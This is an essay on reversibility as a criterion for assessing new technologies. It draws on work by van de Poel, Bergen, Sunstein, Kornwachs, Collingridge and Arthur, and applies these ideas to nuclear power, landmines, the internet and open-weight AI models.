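# Reversibility as a criterion for assessing new technologies, from the precautionary principle to AI governance

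## Assessing a technology before its effects are known

A new technology is reversible to the extent that people can stop its further spread and undo its unwanted effects. For an artificial intelligence (AI) model, this can depend heavily on how the model is offered. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and customers use it over a network, so the provider can switch it off for everyone if it turns out to be harmful. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model has learned, and use them to run and alter the model. The provider can take down its download page, but nobody can collect the copies already made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls such releases irreversible for this reason. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of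 Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from the fact that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

On the day of release, both providers may have known equally little about what people would do with the model, but they differ in what they can do about those uses afterwards. The case for reversibility as a criterion rests on this difference, because assessors can often judge it, at least in part, while the effects are still unknown.

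### Why forecasts of costs and benefits fail

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, to inform decisions about it. Most approaches of the past few decades have aimed to improve foresight. Van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) includes among them constructive technology assessment, responsible innovation and the programmes on ethical, legal and social questions that accompanied the Human Genome Project. These approaches rest on the hope that designers who learn of a problem early can design around it.

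When regulators turn foresight into a number, they usually do so by risk assessment. The analyst lists the harms that could occur, gives each a probability *p* and a size *h*, multiplies the two and adds up the results:

expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

A hypothetical chemical plant has one possible accident, which would cost 50 million euros and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected harm is 50,000 euros a year. A safety valve that prevents the accident is therefore worth buying at 20,000 euros a year but not at 200,000.

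The calculation works only if the analyst has every number in it. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, distinguishes the ways the numbers can be missing. Under risk, in the strict sense, the analyst knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, in the sense that goes back to the economists Knight and Keynes, the analyst can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for the probabilities. If the chance of the accident at the plant could be anything from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the expected harm is between 500 and 500,000 euros a year, and the analyst can't tell whether either valve is worth its price.

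Under ignorance, the outcomes themselves are unknown. An assessment can't account for a harm that nobody has thought of, however wide a range of probabilities it uses. Stirling's examples include the thinning of the ozone layer and the cattle disease BSE, whose odds nobody could have calculated beforehand because the mechanisms came as a surprise. Stirling adds a further condition, ambiguity, in which people disagree about what counts as a harm or how to compare harms, sometimes long after the event. In practice, all these conditions tend to occur together. Stirling accepts that risk assessment remains the right tool for familiar systems that behave predictably.

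If probabilities are degrees of belief, an analyst can always give a best guess. This works under uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, as long as the guess is not presented as a measurement. It helps less under ignorance, where some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. The analyst can assign a probability to "something nobody has thought of" but cannot say how large its effects would be, and an expected-value calculation needs both numbers.

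New technologies involve uncertainty and ignorance that more laboratory work can only partly remove. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, lists some practical obstacles to learning more, such as limited budgets and poor data, and some that no budget would overcome. Short tests do not reveal effects that build up over decades or arise only when a technology interacts with other systems, and laboratory conditions differ from those of actual use. Nuclear power remains hard to assess even after six decades of experience. Reactor simulations cannot cover every combination of earthquake, flood and local circumstance, and meltdowns are too rare to yield good statistics. Social effects are even harder to forecast. Nuclear programmes have tended to bring secrecy and centralised authority, but to different degrees in different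 countries.

Waiting for better numbers can also do harm. In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency reviewed fourteen hazards to ask whether earlier action would have cost society less. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, and the first about CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, came in 1974. The Agency observed that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and arrive later. Even an honest comparison of costs can therefore favour inaction. The first of the report's twelve lessons was to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk. However, its cases were hazards that had proved real, so they do not show how often early warnings turn out to be false alarms.

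Foresight can also produce false alarms when people fix on a vivid scenario. Van de Poel's example is "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on the planet. This idea drew attention away from other questions about nanotechnology. Eric Drexler, who came up with it, later conceded that it was unlikely and that those other questions deserved more attention.

Policymakers face the same difficulty with AI, where it is called the "evidence dilemma". As Bengio and colleagues describe it, AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles the older Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change before its effects are known but hard to change afterwards.

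### A new technology as an experiment on society

If the only way to find out what a technology does to a society is to introduce it, its introduction is an experiment. Martin and Schinzinger put this idea into an engineering ethics textbook in 1983, and Krohn and Weyer developed it in the 1990s. For van de Poel, a technology is experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a small computer in a spectacle frame, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental with respect to some of its effects and not others. Engineers have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, which gives them long experience of operating reactors but little experience of waste that has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

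Treating a technology's introduction as an experiment means carrying it out in stages. Those who run it can begin small, watch what happens, and adapt or end it. The Dutch research project on technologies as social experiments, as 4TU presents it, started from the observation that supporters and opponents of a technology both treat its introduction as a one-off decision and disagree about which way it should go. Van de Poel traces the preference for small steps to Karl Popper, who wanted reformers to try changes in a limited part of society first, and to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that governments mostly have to "muddle through" by trial and error.

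A social experiment with a technology differs from a laboratory experiment in several ways. Bergen notes that people often do not recognise a social experiment as one, so they may gather little or no data on it. Its effects are not contained, as the fallout from Chernobyl showed, and it involves far more people, most of whom nobody has asked. According to the *Editors' Overview* of the journal issue on the subject, the philosopher Kroes went further and argued that "control" loses its usual scientific meaning when the object of study is a society with its technology. In the same issue, Schiaffonati proposed a distinction, for experiments with computers, between control in advance, which depends on anticipation, and control after the artefact has entered society. The second kind is useful only if something can still be changed at that point.

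Introducing a technology in small steps may reassure people while teaching them little about the harms of widespread use. An effect that appears only when millions of people use a product will not show up in a trial with a thousand.

### Conditions for a responsible experiment

Medical researchers ask for informed consent from the people they experiment on, and Martin and Schinzinger wanted to apply the same rule to technology. Van de Poel doubts that this would work. Often nobody can identify everyone whom a technology will affect. Even if someone could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to the rest. The information that a sensible person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet.

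So van de Poel went back to the principles behind consent: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. To see what these principles require in practice, he worked article by article through three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) and adapted their requirements to technologies. The following table lists the sixteen resulting conditions in paraphrase.

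| | Condition | Main principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits remains | Avoiding harm |
| 2 | Someone monitors data and risks, with due regard for privacy | Avoiding harm |
| 3 | Those in charge can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to | Avoiding harm |
| 4 | They contain the risks as far as they reasonably can | Avoiding harm |
| 5 | They scale up deliberately, to limit harm and to learn more | Avoiding harm |
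| 6 | They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in | Avoiding harm |
| 7 | The experiment does not undermine resilience | Avoiding harm |
| 8 | Social benefits are a reasonable expectation | Doing good |
| 9 | It is clear who is responsible for what, including for stopping | Doing good |
| 10 | The people affected have information about the experiment | Autonomy |
| 11 | Bodies with democratic legitimacy approve it | Autonomy |
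| 12 | The people affected can influence how it starts, runs and ends | Autonomy |
| 13 | They can withdraw from it | Autonomy |
| 14 | Vulnerable people stay out of it, receive extra protection or gain particularly from it | Justice |
| 15 | Hazards and benefits fall fairly | Justice |
| 16 | Harm is reversible or, failing that, there is compensation | Justice |

Bergen singles out four of these as ways to prepare for an experiment going wrong: being able and willing to stop it, containing risks, avoiding lock-in, and reversing harm.

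The condition on stopping has a direct model in medicine, where the Nuremberg Code and the Helsinki Declaration both provide for ending a trial. The condition covers willingness to stop as well as ability. A company that is able to shut down its product may still be unwilling to, because its income depends on it.

Lock-in occurs when a technology has become very hard to switch away from because so much has been built around it. A drug trial more or less ends when the doctors stop giving the drug, but a power grid or a payment system has no comparable end point. Van de Poel's condition of avoiding lock-in draws on Collingridge's argument that people who learn by trial and error have to stay flexible enough to act on what they learn.

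Containment limits harm, and the condition on reversing harm covers whatever harm containment doesn't prevent. The Helsinki Declaration asks for treatment and compensation when a trial injures someone. Van de Poel puts reversal first and reserves compensation for harm that no one can undo, so he concedes that some harm will be irreversible.

Bergen also infers from these conditions that an experiment on society can be reversible only if the technology in it is reversible. Whether the experiment is reversible therefore depends on whether the technology and whatever has developed around it can be reversed.

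Van de Poel presents these conditions as obligations that hold unless stronger moral reasons override them, and warns against using them as a checklist. A vaccine in an epidemic might fail the condition on reversing harm, since an injection can't be taken back, and still be clearly worth giving. But assessors should still examine whether a technology can be stopped and its effects undone, along with its expected benefits, fairness and consent.

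*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (2023) has since applied the conditions to AI systems at work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Stopping an agent and undoing its actions need separate attention, because its user may be able to halt it at once, but a message it sent a minute earlier will already have arrived.

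Concern about irreversible effects entered public policy through environmental issues. International initiatives of the 1970s contained early forms of the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require protective measures before harm is scientifically certain. German environmental policy gave it legal form in the 1980s, and the Rio Declaration of 1992 referred to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". By 2011, the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was setting out reasons for keeping decisions about nuclear waste repositories reversible and the waste retrievable. Bergen extended the idea to nuclear energy technologies in general in 2017. Public rules on AI in the European Union and Canada also mention reversibility. In 2026 it became a regular theme in work on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues addressed it in February, and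 in August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stated that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never undo that decision. The co-authors included staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself.

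## What it means for a technology to be reversible

In one sense nothing is reversible, because time runs in only one direction. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a person who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never have that afternoon back. A country that delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years permanently loses the chance to have the oil five years earlier. When a government builds a highway in May, the land can't be used for anything else that month, even if a later government removes the road.

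Whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it. Described narrowly enough, as exactly what happened at one place and time, every act is irreversible, so the term can't distinguish one technology from another. It is useful only when the description specifies a state that somebody could restore, such as a field without a road on it. Even then, Sunstein suspects that there is no clear line between the reversible and the irreversible, and that the question is usually how much reversal would cost. People can often restore developed land, but sometimes the cost is prohibitive, and sometimes no amount of money would be enough.

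### Who reverses what, at what cost and by when

The word also has different meanings in different fields. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and works out what each applies to and whether it implies a value judgment. In thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, every real process is irreversible because none can be perfectly reversed. In medicine, hearing loss is irreversible if no treatment can restore the hearing. In economics, an investment is irreversible if the investor can't recover the money, as with the cost of an advertising campaign. Buying a factory machine can be irreversible in this sense even if the machine is easy to remove, because the owner may not get the money back.

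Researchers often discuss irreversibility without defining it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, screened the full text of 996 scientific articles. Irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part in 91 of them, and about three quarters of these gave no definition. The reviewers found two senses in use. Extinction is categorically irreversible, because nothing brings the species back. Other changes are irreversible only relative to a timescale that matters to people. Two influential studies of climate tipping points used a "political" horizon of less than 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The loss of an ice sheet that would regrow in 5,000 years is irreversible over 100 or 1,000 years but reversible over 10,000.

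The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change changed its definition of irreversibility between its fifth and sixth assessment reports, and Buhr and colleagues quote both versions. The fifth report defined a change as irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the change itself took. The sixth instead compared recovery time with the timescale of interest. Suppose a lake turns murky in two years and would clear by itself in twenty. Under the first definition, the change is irreversible because twenty years is much longer than two. Under the second, it is irreversible for a fishing business that has to survive the next three years, but reversible for a planner considering the next century. Both definitions count only natural recovery, so neither accounts for people cleaning the lake. This suits research on ice sheets, but the reversibility of a technology depends largely on what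 people can do.

Whether a change can be reversed depends on what people are able and willing to pay, so a poor country may be unable to afford a clean-up that is feasible for a rich one. The same change can also be reversible for some people and not for others. Suppose a company buys farmland to grow biofuel crops and gives up after three years. The company can sell the land and recover most of its money, but the farmers who used to live from the land may have spent what they received for it and be unable to buy it back.

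People can also disagree about what must be restored. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's "functional performance", and judges it by how long the impacts last, what it costs to revoke the decision, and whether something else can replace what was lost. If a flood destroys an ordinary road bridge, a new one restores everything most people wanted from it, but if the bridge was a medieval monument, a new one restores only the crossing.

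Reversibility is the ability of some agent to stop a technology's spread and undo its unwanted effects, and it is a matter of degree. Verbruggen's scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Anyone who calls a technology reversible should be able to say who could reverse it, what they would bring back, how much it would cost and how long it would take.

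### Lost flexibility and the loss of something unique

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have one of two things in mind. The first, which comes from economics, is a loss of flexibility. Someone commits resources, can't get them back, and so can't act on better information when it arrives, which is why it can be worth paying to keep a choice open. The second, which comes from environmental ethics, is the loss of something unique that nothing else, including money, can replace. In Sunstein's view, climate change best fits the first and the extinction of species the second.

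If a dam destroys a wild river, engineers might build an artificial watercourse with the same flow, but people who valued the river for its origin and history would still have lost it. Sunstein argues that people do not value a species in the way they value an equivalent sum of money, and that anyone who enters its loss as one more cost has misunderstood the kind of loss. He does not conclude that unique things are infinitely valuable, since people pay only limited sums to protect endangered species and take some precautions but not others to protect their own children.

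Sunstein admits that the second conception does not provide a rule for making decisions. A regulator who accepts that a loss would be unique must still decide how much to give up to prevent it. But the conception does affect what counts as undoing a loss. In Sunstein (2018), *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, a loss is irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if what can be done is not enough. Sunstein adds that perhaps outsiders can never know whether it is enough. If so, the developer of a technology is badly placed to declare that its victims have been fully compensated.

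### Stopping and undoing

While Sunstein's subject is harm, Bergen asked what would make a technology reversible, and identified two conditions by comparing the early history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States. The American programme grew fast until the early 1970s. Costs then rose, safety rules tightened, opponents gained access to the courts, and by the end of the decade applications for new plants had stopped. The United States had in that sense stopped, but its existing plants went on producing electricity and radioactive waste, and the industry and its regulator remained in place. Bergen concluded that the ability to stop was only one of the two conditions for reversibility.

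A technology is fully reversible if it meets two conditions. People can stop its further development and deployment in a society (the stopping condition), and they can undo the undesirable outcomes of both (the undoing condition). These outcomes include institutions and ideas as well as pollution. If a nuclear programme has concentrated decisions in a small technical elite, or tied electricity generation to weapons, people may want to undo those arrangements too.

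People can also undo part of a technology without stopping the rest. In the 1960s the French state utility, EDF, began to separate power generation from the military aims of the country's atomic energy commission, and later replaced the French gas-graphite reactor with a pressurised-water design based on an American one. The nuclear programme continued and grew, and Bergen calls these changes a partial reversal.

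Perfect undoing would mean going back in time and starting again. Bergen (2015), in *Reversible Experiments*, describes four practical substitutes and ranks them by how close they come to that ideal. A hypothetical factory whose storage tank leaks solvent into a lake shows how they differ:

1. **Remediation.** The owner removes the tank, and bacteria already living in the lake break down the solvent.
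2. **Reconstruction.** The owner removes the tank, but the lake does not recover by itself, so workers dredge the mud and restock the fish.
3. **Containment.** The tank and the polluted ground stay where they are, behind a wall that keeps the solvent away from people.
4. **Compensation.** The wall fails or was never possible, and the owner pays the people who can no longer fish.

Remediation and reconstruction eliminate the source of the problem, while containment and compensation leave it in place. Bergen regards the latter two as stopgaps for technologies that people did not know how to make more reversible. The four can be combined in order, with reconstruction dealing with what remediation can't, containment with what reconstruction can't, and compensation with what is left. Bergen is wary of claims that a technology has become more reversible because its victims will receive money.

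Designers have to prepare these options in advance. If the factory's chemists choose a solvent that no organism can break down, they have ruled out remediation before any of it leaks. Bergen therefore wants designers to aim for remediation or reconstruction from the start. But the equipment needed to undo one technology's effects can itself become hard to abandon.

The ranking works better for harm to places than for harm to people. If someone has died from drinking the water, removing the tank and dredging the lake will protect the neighbours, but all that can be done about the death is to compensate the family. Bergen developed the four strategies for radioactive waste and expected that other technologies might need different ones.

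### Why reversibility depends on agents

Both of Bergen's conditions begin with the words "the ability to". Bergen concluded that reversibility lies in what agents can do, rather than being an inherent characteristic of an artefact. What they can do varies with the laws, institutions and infrastructure around them, so two identical reactors in different countries can differ in how reversible they are. In India, the atomic energy agencies answered directly to the prime minister and worked in strict secrecy, so opponents had few ways to stop nuclear projects. In the United States, the privately owned industry could keep less secret, and new environmental laws let opponents go to court.

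When Bergen applied the stopping condition to a particular case, the question was whether an authorised body would be reasonably able to switch to an alternative if problems arose. The answer depends on what that body can do, so it can change while the hardware stays the same. A regulator may lose its powers, for example, or the only firm that made the alternative may close. Nobody can therefore certify a technology as permanently reversible.

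The design of the artefact still matters because it affects what the agents around it can do. In Bergen's account, the undoing condition depends mostly on design, while the stopping condition depends mostly on the institutions and public debate around a technology.

### Retracting a technology

Kornwachs (2021), in *Ist das Technik oder kann das weg?* (roughly, "Is this technology or can it go?"), instead treats reversibility as a property of technologies themselves. He first distinguishes a reversible technology from a machine that can run a process backwards. A pumped-storage power station generates electricity by letting water fall and can use surplus electricity to pump it back up, so the process is partly reversible, with some energy lost each way. But this is little evidence of whether the station itself could be removed. Kornwachs expects restoring a valley flooded by a dam to be harder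 than clearing away wind turbines.

Kornwachs is interested in whether people can take a technology back, which he calls retractability. A technology is weakly retractable if people can replace it, or parts of it, with another that does the job at least as well, and can dispose of the old one with tolerable effort. It is strongly retractable if they can switch it off, dismantle it and dispose of it without seriously impairing the larger system it belonged to. An autopilot is strongly retractable because the pilot can turn it off at any time and fly the aircraft, but the powered steering of a fighter jet is not, because the pilot would lose control without it.

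Kornwachs then builds a table from three distinctions. The first is how much of the technology people withdraw: a component, a subsystem, the whole technology, or its "organisational shell", meaning everything around a device that has to work for the device to work. A refrigerator's shell includes little more than a paid electricity bill, while a car's includes roads, fuel, spare parts, traffic law and driving lessons. The second distinction is whether a new technology replaces the old one or something that already exists takes over its function. The third is how far the withdrawal goes, from switching off through dismantling to disposal. Four levels, two kinds of succession and three stages give 24 cells. The table below keeps his numbering and adds some of the examples he assigned to cells, including easy and difficult cases.

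| | Replaced: switch off | Replaced: dismantle | Replaced: dispose of | Not replaced: switch off | Not replaced: dismantle | Not replaced: dispose of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Component** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 Computer scrap | 6 Space debris |
| **Subsystem** | 7 | 8 | 9 Old roads and railways | 10 Released genetically modified organisms | 11 Landmines | 12 Plastic waste |
| **Organisational shell** | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
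| **Whole technology** | 19 The internet | 20 Wind turbines | 21 Nuclear power stations | 22 The internet | 23 Opencast mines | 24 Radioactive waste |

Reversibility increases from left to right and from top to bottom in the table. A technology would be most reversible if people could do without all of it and dispose of every trace (cell 24). Some pairs of cells cannot be ranked, because one is further right, the other is lower down, and Kornwachs gives no rule for weighing the two directions against each other. For example, a technology whose subsystems people can dispose of without replacement (cell 12) is further right but higher up than one that they can switch off as a whole once a replacement exists (cell 19).

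The grid gives no examples for the organisational shell, although much of what makes a car hard to give up lies there. It also omits cost and time. Kornwachs addresses cost in the accompanying text, where he requires that withdrawal be possible on acceptable economic terms. This makes reversibility depend partly on circumstances, although it was meant to be a property of the technology, and brings his position closer to Bergen's than his starting point suggests.

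Kornwachs wants engineers to consider reversibility when they assess new technologies. He proposes adding it to the eight values in VDI 3780, a guideline on technology assessment from the Association of German Engineers. Those values are functionality, economic efficiency, prosperity, safety, health, environmental quality, personal development and the quality of society. Assessors would ask in advance whether people could ever give the technology up altogether, and under what conditions someone could switch off, dismantle, reuse or replace it if it stopped being safe or socially acceptable. Designers would plan for the end of the technology's use from the start, for instance by making it modular and planning its disassembly together with its assembly. Kornwachs also thinks the debate should cover business models that aim to make AI systems indispensable to the customers who install them.

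The eight values already conflict with one another, so assessors have to set priorities. A ninth would add to the conflicts, and Kornwachs does not say how much weight it should have. The case for adding it depends on whether it covers something the other eight miss.

### Severity, safety and related ideas

Reversibility resembles safety more than any other value, but Kornwachs distinguishes them using the example of a bunker, which is comparatively safe and very hard to remove. Bergen makes a similar point about waste. A container guaranteed never to leak would protect people as well as a process that destroyed the waste, but it would be less reversible because the waste would still exist. Someone who cares only about safety has no reason to prefer destroying the waste. That preference makes sense for people who doubt the guarantee or may later want the site or the material for something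 else.

Error-friendliness is a system's ability to tolerate mistakes, so that a wrong command or a broken part does only limited damage. Kornwachs had earlier proposed it as an additional value for VDI 3780. Reversible parts make a system more error-friendly, because an operator can remove the one that has failed. But an error-friendly system is not necessarily reversible. Modern computers tolerate many user errors, but an office could not remove its computers without losing the work they do.

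Resilience is the capacity to absorb a disturbance and keep functioning. Ecologists often draw it as a ball in a valley. After a small push, the ball rolls up the side and back, but a large push sends it over the ridge into the next valley. How resilience affects reversibility depends on what is resilient. Pollution is easier to undo in a resilient lake, because much of it clears naturally. A resilient technology, however, may be harder to stop.

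Severity is how bad a harm is. Sunstein notes that irreversibility often makes a bad effect worse because the effect lasts. But a permanent effect can also be trivial. Removing wisdom teeth is permanent, yet no special principle is needed to prevent it, and Sunstein would say the same of losing a tiny forest without wildlife. Severe harms can also be repairable. In Germany, people have turned land devastated by opencast lignite mining into lakes and recreation areas, although the work can take several decades.

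| | Small harm | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Irreversible** | The loss of a wisdom tooth, or of a tiny forest without wildlife | The extinction of a species, or deaths from air pollution |
| **Repairable** | A wrong machine setting that an operator corrects the same day | A landscape devastated by opencast mining |

An assessor has to consider both reversibility and the size of the harm, because someone who looked only at reversibility would rank the loss of a wisdom tooth as more serious than the mine. Looking only at size would mean treating the mine and the extinction alike, even though later generations can do something about the mine.

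### Four cases

The definitions disagree even about the autopilot, which looks like the easiest case. Under Kornwachs's first definition, it is strongly retractable. Kornwachs later uses the same words for a different scale, on which components are weakly reversible, subsystems are moderately reversible, and only the shell or the whole technology is strongly reversible. On that scale the autopilot, a subsystem of the aircraft, is moderately reversible. Bergen's stopping condition concerns a society's use of autopilots, not their use on one flight, so the off switch does very little to establish that autopilots meet it. Airlines could give up autopilots only if enough pilots could fly long routes by hand, and pilots would lose that ability if they stopped practising, even if every off switch still worked.

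Landmines show the opposite pattern. A willing army can meet the stopping condition today by laying no more of them, but undoing is hard. Kornwachs lists landmines among the irreversible technologies and cites a 1998 estimate that clearing them all at the pace of that time would take about 500 years. But workers can remove any single mine, and clearing them five times as fast would cut the time to 100 years, so the estimate depends as much on how much effort governments were making as on the mines themselves. Minefields are reversible given enough time and money, but no amount of either can reverse the loss of a leg, which is the kind of loss that Sunstein's second conception describes.

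Kornwachs calls the internet a strongly irreversible technology, because so much of the world's communication runs over it that the consequences of withdrawing it are unthinkable. He also calls it a flexible structure, since operators can change or cut the connections between its parts without impairing its main function, which also helps it survive many failures. Individual parts of the internet are therefore reversible even though the whole is not. The prospects for reversal look better under Bergen's two conditions than under retractability. Very few people want to abolish the internet, but many want to remove particular effects, and a partial reversal of the French kind could remove some of them while the network keeps running.

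The definitions differ most in how they classify an AI model whose weights are public, because the result depends on who is trying to withdraw it. For a firm that uses the model to sort its post, the model is weakly retractable if another program can do the work, and strongly retractable if the staff can. The firm can withdraw the model by deleting its copy. The developer can stop work on the next version, but the stopping condition fails for the copies already released. In Sunstein's terms, the release itself destroys nothing unique but reduces flexibility. An assessor using Kornwachs's table would mark the model as easy for the firm to remove, but would find that nobody can switch it off worldwide.

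## Why technologies become hard to stop

As in the autopilot example, people can lose the ability to stop a technology even when its off switch still works. Companies invest in it, workers train for it and other technologies come to rely on it, until it is locked in. The stopping condition can fail this way without anyone deciding to make the technology permanent.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this problem its best-known form in 1980. While a technology is new enough to control, people can't know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody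 could have predicted the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. Today those problems are well known, but changing the car's role is very difficult.

The dilemma does not specify how difficult late control has to be. Much of Collingridge's work was about making it easier, and Genus and Stirling find that people who cite the dilemma seldom engage with this part. From cases that included high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, Collingridge identified long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as features that make a technology inflexible. If a project takes ten years to build, its mistakes may come to light only after most of the money has been spent. Large units, such as dams, rule out small trials because they cannot be tested in part.

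Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of extra electricity. One large power station would take ten years to build and cost 5 billion euros. Ten small stations would cost 600 million euros each, or 6 billion in total. If the forecast is right, the large station saves a billion euros. But suppose that after four years demand has risen by only 300 megawatts and stopped growing. If the region had built small stations as demand rose, it would have spent 1.8 billion euros on three of them and could order no more. If it had chosen the large station, it would have spent perhaps 2 billion euros on a building site, and would have to either write that off or spend another 3 billion to finish a station much larger than it needs.

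Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and advised decision-makers to prefer options where this is low. If they can't estimate it in advance, he advised them to prefer options with low fixed costs, because they will lose less if they abandon them. He also recommended technologies whose faults show up quickly and make little difference to the final result. This flexibility costs money, which in the example is the billion euros that the large station would have saved.

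Some technologies also hide the evidence that they were a mistake. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity planning. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast high demand and build enough capacity to meet it. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the growth in demand then seems to confirm the forecast. Constituencies that have "accreted around the technology", as *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, also obstruct late control. Collingridge added that experts tend to be too optimistic and often work for the large organisations already committed to the technology.

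Collingridge wanted decisions made in small steps, with power shared among interest groups that could each veto a step. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to identify the people affected or how to give them real influence. A veto can also prevent a hasty commitment, but a group that profits from a technology could use it to block the technology's removal.

### How chance can decide which technology wins

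Lock-in can arise even if nobody plans badly or defends a vested interest. The economist Brian Arthur showed this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) with a model of two technologies, A and B, that have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more useful or cheaper as more people adopt it. There are two equally common kinds of customer, one that naturally prefers A and one that naturally prefers B. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology offers more at that moment.

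Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces a version with numbers. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, the next customer's benefit is:

| | From adopting A | From adopting B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who prefers A | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| Customer who prefers B | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first, everyone chooses their favourite, so the lead moves back and forth like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. But a customer who prefers B will choose A once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, because 8 + 0.1*a* is then greater than 10 + 0.1*b*. With 80 adoptions of A and 58 of B, for instance, this customer gets 16 from A and 15.8 from B. From then on, both kinds of customer choose A, so its lead can only grow.

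If customers keep coming, one technology will eventually gain a lead of 21. The mathematics of random walks gives an average wait of 441 customers, and each technology is equally likely to get the lead. An observer who knew every customer's preferences could predict that one technology would take over the market, but not which. Technologies with diminishing returns lose their appeal as they spread, which leaves room for others. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams.

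The model also shows how the cost of control rises. If a government pays a subsidy of 1 to everyone who adopts B, beginning with the first customer, B's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 74%. If the government waits until A has 150 adopters and B has 50, customers who prefer B get 23 from A and 15 from B, so a subsidy of 1 changes nobody's choice. The subsidy would have to exceed 8, and the necessary amount grows with every further adoption. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to work could swing the whole market to B, so it's hard for a government to keep both technologies in use. For the subsidy of 1 to help, the government would have had to know that it wanted B at the start, when, as Collingridge pointed out, it would have had the least information.

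In this version, neither technology is better for everyone. In another version, all customers have the same preferences. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with each adoption, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first customer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one ever adopts B. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 after the same number.

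### Do markets correct their mistakes?

Economists call a process path dependent if its outcome depends on the sequence of earlier events and not only on present conditions. The width of railway track, or gauge, is an example. According to Puffert, the British engineer George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal tramways he had worked with. Most engineers have since favoured a wider one, but over half of the world's railways use Stephenson's gauge, because trains have to fit the track and each line benefits from matching its neighbours.

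*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, is the main critique of Arthur's conclusions. It distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people regret the choice later but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, a better outcome was available at an acceptable cost, and people knew or could have known this, but they ended up with the worse one anyway. Only the third degree would show that markets fail. Liebowitz and Margolis consider it very unlikely, because if a technology will eventually be worth more than its rival, somebody can make money by buying the rights to it, selling it below cost to the first customers and recovering the loss later. Arthur's model excludes this because nobody in it owns a technology or sets its price.

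Liebowitz and Margolis's main case is the contest between two home video formats, Betamax and VHS. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years with Betamax, a lead that should have helped it lock in customers. But its first cassettes held only an hour of recording, while VHS machines went on sale in the United States in 1977 with up to four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. In the studies they consider reliable, the rival Dvorak layout has an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most.

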